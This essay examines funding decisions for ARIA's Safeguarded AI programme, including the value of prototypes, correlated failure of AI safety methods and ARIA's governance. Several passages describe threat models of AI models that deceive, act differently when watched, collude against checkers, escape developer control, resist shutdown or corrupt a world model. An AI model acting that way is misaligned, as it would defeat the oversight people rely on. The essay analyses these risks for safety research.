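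The claim about cost had the clearest test. A verified controller would have to beat unverified ones in simulation, both in ordinary performance and in recovering from adverse events. Dalrymple also wanted problems in a range of sizes, including some that were almost trivial, some that were routine for existing methods, and some that were too large for anyone to solve today. This range would have made failure much more informative. Funders would learn little about whether the approach can compete if a verified controller failed only on the largest problems, but failure on problems that ordinary controllers handle every day would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

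ARIA never ran that test. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare bids for a single £18 million award, so this stage paid for proposals rather than experiments. It then cancelled the award. Dalrymple told ARIA he had come to expect that no team would win, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the money was meant to develop. Several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, supported his view.

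The cancellation shows the value of information that arrived while ARIA could still move the £18 million. But that information came from outside the programme, and it answered whether ARIA needed to pay for the work. It is still unknown whether a verified controller can compete with an unverified one.

The most convincing evidence for the claim about adoption would be several organisations running verified systems in production, paying for them out of their own budgets and keeping them after the grant ends. A single subsidised user would be much weaker evidence. ARIA did look for cheap evidence of adoption early. After feedback on the first draft of the plan, Dalrymple moved the initial work on applications from last in the funding sequence to second. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for ten teams to start this work, with another £8.4 million to follow about a year later.

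One of those teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's programme page. Interviews can quickly reveal a requirement that would rule a product out. They are weaker evidence that anyone will buy it, because the sceptics' claim is about what companies will choose when they can also buy ordinary AI. ARIA has since dropped the £8.4 million stage too.

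The newer cybersecurity projects should produce evidence faster. ARIA plans for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they build. Whether companies then install the verified software will be direct evidence about adoption, at least for software. But most of the technical evidence will concern proofs about code. L's funder already has good reason to be optimistic about proofs, and much less reason to be optimistic about models of the physical world.

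### Should prototypes have come first?

Some of the plan's critics thought ARIA could have learned more for less money. Ryan Greenblatt had the impression that most of the technical work had gone into improving the mathematical foundations, for instance by funding logicians and category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together. He would have started with minimal prototypes aimed at the main points of disagreement. He expected them to fail, and thought that was a reason to build them sooner. Any of Dalrymple's supporters who expected the prototypes to work also had a reason to build them, since a success would have surprised many people.

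Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a similar argument about the 2023 roadmap's video-game demonstration, which he called an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". He argued that somebody should have built it by then if it was simple, and that otherwise people should know the plan was harder than it looked. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending this kind of research to policymakers, so the missing information would have changed at least his decision.

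It is less clear what the demonstration would have tested. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year under Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, couldn't work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was meant to be, and said that Kosoy couldn't either. A prototype that its proponents can't describe precisely will not settle an argument, because each side can interpret the result as it likes.

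ARIA later asked for something close to what the critics wanted. In January 2025, its *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for projects of up to two years, outside the main programme. Its first example was a largely self-contained prototype of the Safeguarded AI workflow in increasingly advanced environments, such as Atari games. ARIA also invited constructive criticism of the programme's key assumptions. It said it would consider whether a successful project would teach or demonstrate something important, and whether promising early results would persuade ARIA to "double down" with more money. This is nearly a question about the value of information, but it leaves out bad results, which are also valuable if they would persuade ARIA to stop something.

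ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects funded this way. Judging by their titles, most are theory, benchmarks for AI systems that write proofs, or tools for extracting knowledge from text. An Oxford project on safe planning and logically constrained learning looks closest to a prototype of the workflow.

A game is also an easy test in one respect, because its rules are already written as a computer program. Greenblatt's doubts were largely about modelling the real world, where nobody has such a program. Many approaches that are hopeless for a power grid might therefore work for an Atari game.

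How much that matters depends on what the funder would do without the test. With L's original estimates, the funder would choose S. Suppose a £500,000 prototype always succeeds if L's technical steps will work, but also succeeds in nine out of ten cases where they won't. A success raises the chance that the steps will work only from 8% to 8.8%, which makes L worth about 220 units, so the funder still chooses S. Although the prototype is cheap, it can't change the decision, because the funder chooses S whether it succeeds or fails.

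A funder who believes in AI-written proofs but not in the gloomier view of adoption values L at 400 units and would fund it by default. There is an 84% chance that L is hopeless, and the prototype exposes one hopeless case in ten, which frees the money for S. That adds about 22 units, a good return on £500,000. An easy test is therefore more useful to a funder already committed to L, as ARIA was, than to a sceptic, who learns more from a harder test that a hopeless approach would probably fail.

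### When failure teaches little, or too late

The £6 million test was convenient because a failure showed that L couldn't work. Most failed research shows less, because the team may have been weak, the design poor or the computers too slow. During the Second World War, American officials at first backed five different ways of producing material for an atomic bomb. As Scherer recounts, separating uranium in centrifuges was among the most promising in December 1941. It proved intractable, and officials cancelled the production plant in November 1942. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted a bomb, so the failure in 1942 didn't show that the method could never work.

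The same caution applies to the claim that nobody can specify safety. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is false, and that if it is false, a good team has a 30% chance of refuting it within three years. If one team fails, the chance that the claim is false drops only to 41%. If five independent teams all fail, it drops to 14%. Nelson's parallel projects therefore make failure easier to interpret as well as success more likely.

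Five teams that share the same foundations are less informative than five with different foundations, because one mistake could make them all fail. Ammann describes category theory as the programme's bet for its modelling language. If that bet fails, the result will be strong evidence against this way of building a world model, but much weaker evidence against other ways. Outsiders would have learned even less from the cancelled machine-learning work, because its methods would mostly have stayed secret. If it had failed, other funders might never have learned why.

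Even a clear result can't guide a funder who has already spent the money. The demonstrations in the first plan would mostly have come near the end of the programme, too late to redirect much of the £59 million. The small projects have a similar problem. ARIA planned to choose them in March 2025, so a two-year project would finish in about spring 2027, but Ammann reported that the tooling work was fully funded by May 2026.

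Governments and AI companies may decide even sooner. In the invented example, with L's original estimates, the perfect test is worth running unless the chance that its result will come too late to use is above 85%. With the later estimates, the limit is 34%. Someone who shares Dalrymple's view that the original method needed to be ready by 2026 would put the chance of a late result well above 34%.

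Ammann has yet to decide whether faster progress in formal methods would justify another call for applications in 2027, and somebody will have to decide whether to maintain the toolkit once the programme ends. If a prototype failed in early 2027 for a reason that outsiders could understand, the result would come early enough to inform both decisions.

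## Diversifying against the joint failure of empirical safety methods

The comparison between L and S has so far valued each programme on its own. But a safety method matters most when the other methods have failed, and this gives supporters of guaranteed-safe AI another argument:

1. The main empirical safety methods may all fail together.
2. If guaranteed-safe AI fails, it will probably be for other reasons.
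3. A small chance of success in guaranteed-safe AI can therefore be worth more than a much better chance of adding one more empirical method.

The argument is about correlated failure, in which several methods fail together because they rest on the same assumption. Suppose the people who train, test and monitor a model all assume it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A model that can tell when it is being watched could then defeat all three methods at once.

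### What a fourth method adds

Suppose developers rely on three methods to prevent a catastrophe. Each fails 30% of the time, and any one that works is enough. (These numbers are invented.) If the methods fail independently, all three fail together 2.7% of the time. A fourth method like them would lower this to 0.8%, a cut of 1.9 percentage points. A long shot with a 10% chance of working would cut the 2.7% by only 0.3 points, so the funder should pay for the fourth method.

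Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three methods 15% of the time. Each method still fails 30% of the time overall, so it must fail by itself in 17.6% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is now

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ ≈ 15.5%.

The shared cause would defeat the fourth method too, so adding that method cuts the risk by only 0.4 points. The long shot cuts the risk by 1.5 points if the shared cause doesn't affect it. That reverses the ranking, although every method is as reliable as before.

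| Chance of the shared cause | All three methods fail | Cut from a fourth method | Cut from an independent long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 6.7% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 15% | 15.5% | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 25% | 25.0% | 0.02 points | 2.5 points |

The long shot overtakes the fourth method when the chance of the shared cause reaches about 8%.

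Each cut is the chance that the existing methods all fail, multiplied by the chance that the new method works when they do. If the methods have no shared cause of failure, the fourth method works in 70% of those cases. If there is a 15% chance of a shared cause, it works in only 2.5%, because the shared cause is nearly always the reason the other three failed. A long shot at the same price therefore needs more than a 2.5% chance of working in those cases to beat the fourth method. If L's chance doesn't depend on the other methods, its original 2% is slightly too low, the 4% estimate with AI-written proofs is enough, and the later 0.8% is much too low.

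Correlated failure could also reduce S's value. Suppose S would supply the fourth method, and the funder estimated its value at 270 units by assuming that methods fail independently. With the shared cause at 15%, the fourth method removes only about a fifth as much risk as the funder assumed, so S is worth about 55 units. That is less than any of the earlier estimates of L's value, the lowest of which was 80 units. But a funder who had already allowed for the overlap shouldn't reduce S's value again.

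Engineers have long dealt with this problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, notes that when two safety barriers rarely fail by themselves, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures. It proposes building barriers that differ in what they measure, the technology they use or where they get their power.

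The calculation favors empirical methods because it treats each one as a complete backup for the others. A monitor may work only because training has already made the model mostly honest, in which case the monitor is not a separate layer of protection.

### Do empirical methods share weaknesses?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count how often safety methods fail together during one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) approach the question theoretically. They point out that if ten methods each failed a tenth of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together a tenth of the time, and using ten methods would be no safer than using one.

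Dung and Mai chose seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and seven conditions that might defeat them. Drawing on the literature, they judged whether each condition would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions are:

- Cost: developers won't pay for the technique or accept the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
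- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people using them to check one another.
- Spillover: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging: checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

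In the table of their judgements, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback: another model rates them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
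| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two AI systems argue before a human judge | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering: researchers alter patterns inside the model | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
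| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to today's models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky.

The table is better at showing where to look for correlated failure than how much of it there is. A "yes" could mean a 5% chance of failure or a 90% chance, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail in different cases. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The table also omits testing and monitoring, which Dung and Mai thought promising partly because these methods differ so much from the techniques it includes.

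Dalrymple was more pessimistic about testing. In ARIA's 2024 plan, he argued that current techniques "cannot be relied upon to ensure safety, even in combination", and his main examples were evaluations and red-teaming. Users can build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than testers can try.

That shows both methods have large gaps, but not that those gaps are in the same places. The gaps overlap most when a model misbehaves only in situations nobody thinks to try, or when it recognises a test and behaves well until the test ends.

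Software engineers have measured a similar overlap. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. Across a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

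Redundancy still helped. One program failed an average of 387 tests, while three programs deciding by majority vote failed 131. But if the programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed less than one of the million tests. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have greatly overstated how safe the combined programs were.

The overlap can be even larger when AI systems check other AI systems. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI checkers gave about as much protection as 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones, while a rule-based check plus one AI checker was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. On the same scale, two of the methods in the invented example are worth about 1.4 independent methods when the shared cause has a 15% chance. So the 15% assumption is not extreme, although a training method and a monitor probably have less in common than two AI checkers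 do.

The overlap may also be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Would guaranteed-safe AI fail for other reasons?

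Guaranteed-safe AI does have one important kind of independence, in that it doesn't require the AI system to have good intentions. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach is meant for AI that could manipulate people or copy itself out of its developer's control, but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Even if such a system were hostile, it could only give the right answer or refuse if it were limited to Dalrymple's single-answer tasks. A sound proof checker would reject a false proof even from a deceptive model that might fool a monitor.

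The guarantee could still fail because the science behind it was wrong. One of Ammann's examples is a guarantee that a given virus can't infect people. Scientists would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if none of its proteins could get it into a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. The test could wrongly approve a virus if biologists had missed a way into the cell, but that error wouldn't depend on whether an AI model behaves differently when people are watching.

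Dung and Mai did not assess formal verification. The closest technique in their table is Scientist AI, whose only definite weakness is cost. None of the three easiest techniques share that weakness. This supports the claim of independence, but only by analogy, because Scientist AI's safety depends on its having no goals rather than on a proof.

The specification is a more likely source of shared failure. Ammann accepts that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between what people mean by safety and what they manage to write down. If nobody thinks of a certain kind of harm, the testers won't look for it and the proof won't rule it out. Similarly, Ron and colleagues' programs often failed together because they had all started from the same flawed document. A formal specification at least lets outsiders look for what is missing, which they can't easily do when the rules are implicit in a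 model's training.

Guaranteed-safe AI also needs help from the AI systems it is supposed to guard against. Ammann says in the 2026 plan that AI can speed up the work without being trusted blindly, but that how much it helps depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". A program can automatically reject a bad proof but not a subtly wrong world model. As AI writes more of the proofs, safety depends increasingly on people checking the specifications and assumptions.

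This is why Ammann, in her reply to critics, opposes fully automating the world model. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would keep the models simple enough for people to audit. That would preserve much of the independence, but it would be slow. If writing the models takes the thousands of scientists that Dalrymple suggested, developers will be tempted to let AI do more of it, and a deceptive AI system could then corrupt the world model as well as fool the testers.

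Fast AI progress could hurt both approaches. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that this progress has already outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems. Fast progress also led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, though not because the method had failed. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that AI will help more with proofs than with the harder work of modelling and specification. If that work has to wait for superintelligent AI, he says, the method will arrive too late. A commenter on her reply makes a similar objection but thinks AI could still help to secure software in time. A sudden jump in AI capability could therefore defeat existing tests while leaving no time to finish the world model.

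These overlaps matter because the long shot's benefit depends on how likely it is to work when the other methods have failed. Suppose it still has a 10% chance of working overall, but only a 5% chance when the shared cause occurs. Its benefit then falls from 1.5 points to 0.8. If the chance in those cases is 1%, the benefit is 0.2 points, about half of what the fourth method adds. Experts might therefore agree on the 10% overall chance and still disagree about whether the money would be well spent.

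### After a warning, or without one

The same companies and governments would have to adopt both empirical and guaranteed-safe methods. If the empirical methods fail because companies skip tests or ignore the results, those companies are unlikely to choose a slower and more expensive system that comes with a proof. Dung and Mai note that a mathematical guarantee can fail to provide safety if the guaranteed system performs too poorly for anyone to use.

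On the other hand, a visible failure might persuade people to adopt guaranteed-safe AI. In the earlier example, adoption had a 40% chance after a serious warning and a 1% chance without one. L's technical steps had a 16% chance of working once AI could write most of the proofs. L therefore has a 6.4% chance of success if the other methods' failure gives a timely warning, and less than 0.2% if it doesn't. L would beat the fourth method only if at least about 37% of joint failures came with such a warning.

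Whether people would notice a joint failure early depends on its shared cause. They may notice if models are obviously growing too capable for existing tests, but if models are deceptive, the tests will probably keep giving good results until it is too late. Deception is one of the main reasons to want a method that doesn't rely on a model's good behaviour, but it is also the failure least likely to lead anyone to fund one.

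Even after a warning, guaranteed-safe AI wouldn't cover every use. Ammann thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do. If half the danger comes from uses like these, the long shot's 1.5-point benefit falls by half. Governments could ban the uses that nobody can verify, but a ban would cost developers more and make adoption less likely.

ARIA's move towards secure software avoids part of this problem. A water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for AI companies to change how they build models, and its protection doesn't depend on why an AI system went wrong. The firewall relies less on the empirical methods than the original gatekeeper plan did, though it protects against fewer kinds of attack.

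### Whether cheaper research would diversify as well

If the argument for diversifying succeeds, it supports research that doesn't share the empirical methods' weaknesses, which could include many things besides guaranteed-safe AI. Scientist AI is an obvious candidate. Dung and Mai think it is more tractable than iterated amplification, which needs a lot of human work. They expect private AI companies to avoid the cost of both for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded programmes might be better placed to pursue them. That is a good argument for an agency like ARIA to fund expensive safety research, but not for choosing guaranteed-safe AI over Scientist AI.

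Funders may also be able to diversify enough within empirical research. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness that debate and representation engineering definitely share is poor generalisation. They want much more research on combining the two, and note that AI companies already have the infrastructure to do it. If the combination worked, a funder could get much of the benefit of diversification for far less than it would cost to model the physical world. But as far as they knew in 2025, nobody had built debate into a leading general-purpose model. Poor generalisation also threatens six of the seven techniques, so it could easily cause debate and representation engineering to fail together.

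Smaller theoretical projects could compete for funding with an even lower chance of success. Some researchers, for example, are working on the mathematics of agents that would have no reason to resist being shut down. Dung and Mai mention this idea as a possible fallback if today's training methods start to produce models that do resist. Suppose such a project costs £2 million, a thirtieth of L's budget. To compete with the fourth method pound for pound, L needed a 2.5% chance of working when the other methods had failed, whereas this project would need about 0.08%.

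That threshold is low, but chances this small are hard to estimate, and the £2 million would pay only for the theory. Somebody would still have to turn a successful theory into working software and test it, whereas L's budget already covers some of that work. The better reason to fund small projects is that several can start from different assumptions. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a good world model, while an agent that accepts shutdown might not, so a failure in one is only weak evidence about the other's technical prospects.

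Theoretical projects could still fail together for political reasons. Suppose a funder supports many of them, and each is useful only if all the leading developers agree to give up some performance for safety. If there is a 5% chance that the developers will agree, the collection has at most a 5% chance of success, however many projects the funder adds. To diversify against refusal as well, the funder would need some methods that work without the developers' agreement, such as verified software for power and water companies, or methods with such a small loss of performance that developers would have little reason to refuse.

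## ARIA's design and its tolerance of failure

Even if a conventional research funder accepted the argument for diversifying, it would send a proposal like Dalrymple's to a panel of reviewers, and in 2024 many of them would have rejected it as impractical. ARIA has no such panel. It copies an American design that gives one person the money and authority to pursue an idea, and it works under a law that allows for failure.

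### The ARPA model

ARIA's design comes from DARPA, originally called ARPA, the defence agency behind HACMS. A programme there begins with a programme manager, an expert who joins for a few years from a university, a company or an investment firm. In the House of Commons Public Bill Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)* (2021), DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told MPs that people arrive with an expiry date on their badge, so they move fast. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT who studies research funding, pointed out that the short term also discourages managers from giving money to friends, because they will soon need a job in their old field and want to leave with their reputation intact.

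The manager has to make a written case for the programme. DARPA uses a short list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, including what is new about the approach and who would care if it worked. Highnam said the questions look easy but are very hard to answer well.

Once DARPA approves the case, the manager chooses the teams and can change or drop them as results come in. Azoulay contrasted this with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where managers have much less discretion and panels of scientists score the applications. DARPA reviews its programmes too, and Highnam described technical, financial and independent checks, but a team can try an idea without reviewers first agreeing that it is promising.

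The agency also needs some distance from the government department it belongs to. Azoulay mentioned the freedom to hire people from outside the civil service and pay them by different rules.

ARIA has adopted nearly all of this. Its programme directors publish a draft thesis setting out what they think is possible and why, and anyone can comment on it online. They then ask the chief executive for a budget. Ilan Gur, chief executive until early 2026, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that directors review every team each quarter and have "a hard conversation" with any that are off track. The first director to launch a programme decided within six months that two of its projects were not what they had seemed, and ARIA moved to close them.

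### What Parliament gave ARIA

The 2022 Act lets ARIA pay for research through grants, loans, prizes or shares in companies. It can spend the money abroad, though it must consider the benefit to Britain. Section 3, which covers research with a high risk of failure, came into force in January 2023. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy said in its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) that it expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its ambitious goals in full. It hoped the failures would still produce useful by-products, such as a partial solution with uses elsewhere.

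Ministers have few ways to interfere with a particular grant. They choose the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, but the UK Parliament lets them block the appointment of an executive only on grounds of national security. They can also give ARIA orders on those grounds. No minister can dissolve ARIA before February 2032, and even then both Houses would have to agree.

However, the Act doesn't guarantee ARIA any money. ARIA depends on government grants, to which ministers can attach conditions, so a government that lost patience could stop funding new programmes while keeping the agency open.

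So far, governments have been patient with ARIA. The first commitment was £800 million, and Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about 7% of that. The government increased its commitment in the 2025 Spending Review, and that September the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, put ARIA's budget at £1 billion over five years. She put DARPA's at $4 billion a year, roughly fifteen times ARIA's annual budget.

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says the agency spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, five times as much as the year before, against a limit of £183.9 million. ARIA doesn't try to spend up to its limit, because it wants to be able to expand, change or stop programmes as evidence comes in. This seems sensible, since an agency that had to spend its full budget every year would find it hard to stop weak projects.

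### One director's conviction

Dalrymple had spent years developing his ideas about mathematical guarantees for AI. At ARIA he had to publish a thesis, listen to critics and persuade the chief executive, but he didn't need most of the critics to agree with him.

Relying on one person's conviction has a statistical weakness. Suppose ten experts independently estimate the value of Programme L, each with a typical error of 200 units. The average of their estimates has a typical error of about 63 units, but the most enthusiastic expert will overestimate L by about 308 units on average, for the same reason that the project with the highest estimated value usually disappoints. If enthusiasts are the most likely to apply to run a programme, an agency that relies on them will tend to overrate their ideas.

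This calculation assumes that the experts are equally well informed and make unrelated mistakes. In practice, someone who has worked on an idea for years may know things that a reviewer can't learn from an application, and reviewers from one field may all share the same mistake. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects, one of them on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought that project was almost certain to fail and urged him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it and had strong results within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

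Capecchi's story shows that a panel can be badly wrong, but we rarely hear from the scientists who ignored similar advice and failed. To know whether funders should tolerate more failure, we need to compare groups of scientists.

### Does tolerating failure improve research?

The theory comes from a model that Gustavo Manso, one of the paper's co-authors, published in 2011. In it, people can stick with a method they know or try a new one, which will probably do worse at first but may turn out to be much better.

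Suppose a scientist's grant lasts two rounds, using invented numbers for illustration. The known method has a 50% chance in each round of producing a result worth 1 unit. The new method has a 30% chance of working at all, in which case it produces 3 units in both rounds. If it fails in the first round, the scientist goes back to the known method. Trying the new method is worth 2.15 units on average, compared with 1 unit for using the known method in both rounds.

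Now suppose the funder renews the grant only if the first round succeeds. A scientist who wants to keep the laboratory open will choose the known method, because it offers a 50% chance of renewal rather than 30%. Because it punishes early failure, the funder gets 0.75 units on average and loses most of the value it could have had.

A funder who renewed every grant would remove this fear, but would also let scientists do nothing. Manso proposes tolerating failure early, rewarding success later, and giving good feedback in between. The funder may also have to promise not to end a grant after a bad start, even if ending it then looks like the best use of the money.

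To test the theory, Azoulay and colleagues compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, typically supported a scientist for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. If it ended the support, it paid for two more years while the scientist looked for other money. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

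The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in similar fields, who still had to rely largely on NIH funding. The researchers left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and weighted the others to make the two groups more alike. They compared how each scientist's output had changed.

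Appointment by Howard Hughes raised the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less, adjusted for the year, than anything they had written before their appointment. These failures are important evidence, because if Howard Hughes had simply picked brilliant people, there would be no obvious reason for them to fail more often. The scientists also worked on more novel topics and moved further from their earlier work.

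The study wasn't randomised, though, and the judges may have picked people who were about to take risks anyway. Howard Hughes scientists also had lavish budgets. Per dollar, they published no more papers than scientists with NIH money, so tolerance of failure may not have improved value for money. Azoulay and colleagues weren't sure how easily the scheme could grow beyond an elite. The blog Nintil shares that doubt and suggests that such a large effect may not be real.

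The evidence also doesn't fit ARIA well. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people and leaves them alone for years, whereas an ARIA director chooses projects and checks on them every quarter. A research team that might lose its money after six months has the same reason to avoid risky research as the scientist in the example. Quarterly reviews give teams the quick feedback that Manso recommends, but no assurance that the funder will be patient.

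The comparison works better for the directors. Like a Howard Hughes scientist, Dalrymple could move money away from an idea that wasn't working without having to defend the original plan to a panel. He told ARIA that when he doubted the machine-learning work was still worth funding, he cancelled it after one conversation with colleagues and one call to Gur. ARIA may therefore tolerate failure in its directors while being quite strict with its teams. This design is reasonable, but the Howard Hughes study didn't test it.

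The two groups of biologists had similar results for about three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. ARIA's programmes last three to five years by default, so one that followed the same pattern would be ending just as the benefits appeared. Gur told MPs that a successful programme might lead to a second or third. ARIA would have to decide whether to fund a follow-on to Safeguarded AI, which ends in late 2027, before it had seen much of the benefits.

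### Where the model fits

A funding design that is good in general can still be wrong for a particular technology. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research when it serves a practical mission, the technology is at an early stage where progress is still slow but could speed up, and the existing system is bad at turning ideas into working technology.

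Safeguarded AI fitted this description well in 2024. It had a clear purpose, little research of its kind existed, and no company could expect to collect most of the benefits of preventing a catastrophe. The proofs, at least, fit it less well now. AI companies have made such rapid progress on them that they no longer look like a neglected technology in need of a public agency, though models of the physical world still do.

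Azoulay had a different concern, that he could not find a mission for ARIA in the bill that created it. DARPA serves national defence, and its counterpart for energy also has a mission. Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, suggested that ARIA focus on particular areas, such as health. Gur later defended the broad mandate, which he thought had helped ARIA attract people whose ideas fitted nowhere else.

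Dalrymple's programme benefited from that breadth, since an agency for health research would probably never have funded it. An agency with a mission to make AI safe would have faced the difficult question of whether £59 million would do more good in guaranteed-safe AI or in another kind of safety research. But ARIA also has programmes in brain implants, climate research and new materials, so nothing in its structure forces it to choose between L and S.

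### When the director leaves

ARIA relies so heavily on individuals that it is vulnerable when one of them is away. It has had to pause work on Collective Flourishing, a planned programme on tools for making decisions together, while the programme's director is on extended leave.

Safeguarded AI has fared better. Dalrymple moved to a new role as technical adviser, and by May 2026 Nora Ammann was running the programme. She had worked on it as a technical specialist since before the programme began, and ARIA kept the contracts, funding and objectives for the tools unchanged. The written thesis also helped, because Ammann could revise a public document instead of reconstructing what Dalrymple had in mind.

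It is harder to know what ARIA should do when a director changes his mind. ARIA backed Safeguarded AI largely because it trusted Dalrymple's judgement, and he no longer thinks the world will adopt his original strategy in time. A funder that gave his opinion so much weight in 2024 should also give it some weight now. Ammann's revised plan offers other reasons to continue, such as better cybersecurity, but those are reasons to fund a different plan from the one ARIA first backed. A conventional funder might have asked a panel whether it would have chosen the new plan from scratch.

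ARIA's leadership has also changed. Kathleen Fisher became chief executive in February 2026, after running one of DARPA's main technical offices. Earlier in her career she created HACMS, one of the best-known successes in formal methods, so she knows first-hand what they can do and how much work they take. That is a great advantage for Safeguarded AI. Her experience may make her harder to fool than Gur was, but it may also make her more optimistic. She is the person best placed to stop the programme, and her personal view matters more than it would elsewhere because ARIA avoids decisions by committee.

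### Who checks ARIA's judgement?

Parliament exempted ARIA from the public procurement rules of the time and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from most public bodies. ARIA still answers requests for environmental information. DARPA has some special powers, but Highnam stressed that it works within laws and regulations, with oversight at all times. When Onwurah questioned him in 2021, the British government was in a cronyism scandal, and she worried about money going to friends.

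At the committee's first hearing with ARIA, in September 2025, Gur answered that the exemption is "not a mandate to operate in secret". ARIA publishes its theses before it funds anything. The government's auditor checks its accounts, and Parliament receives an annual report. MPs can also ask ministers about ARIA, as one did in May 2026 about money going abroad. The minister replied that more than 80% of the money goes to teams in Britain (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026).

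But nobody outside ARIA can stop a programme they think is a bad idea, except on national security grounds. The committee pressed Gur on this over research into cooling the climate, which campaigners at ETC Group say breaches international agreements. ARIA appointed independent experts to oversee that research. They can see all the information, advise the chief executive and voice concerns publicly without permission, but they cannot veto it. Gur thought giving committees the final decision would narrow the range of research ARIA could fund.

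He is probably right, and the power to complain in public is worth having. The more serious gap for Safeguarded AI is that most of these checks cover only ARIA's conduct. An auditor can find out whether ARIA spent £59 million properly, but not whether guaranteed-safe AI was worth the money. An agency could also meet ARIA's own objectives for 2025–26 while repeatedly making bad bets. Those objectives were to launch seven programmes, set up ways of managing them, and run its operations well. ARIA launched eight, and responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days.

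In ARIA's defence, most of its programmes are too new for anyone to judge their results. The annual programme evaluations it introduced during the year may eventually help with this, if outsiders can read them.

### Remembering the internet

Supporters of the ARPA model usually mention DARPA's greatest successes. Sampat and Cook-Deegan, in *An ARPA for Health Research*, list the internet, GPS and the laser among the technologies DARPA developed or contributed to. Highnam's favourite remark from a departing colleague was, "If you don't invent the internet at DARPA, you get a B."

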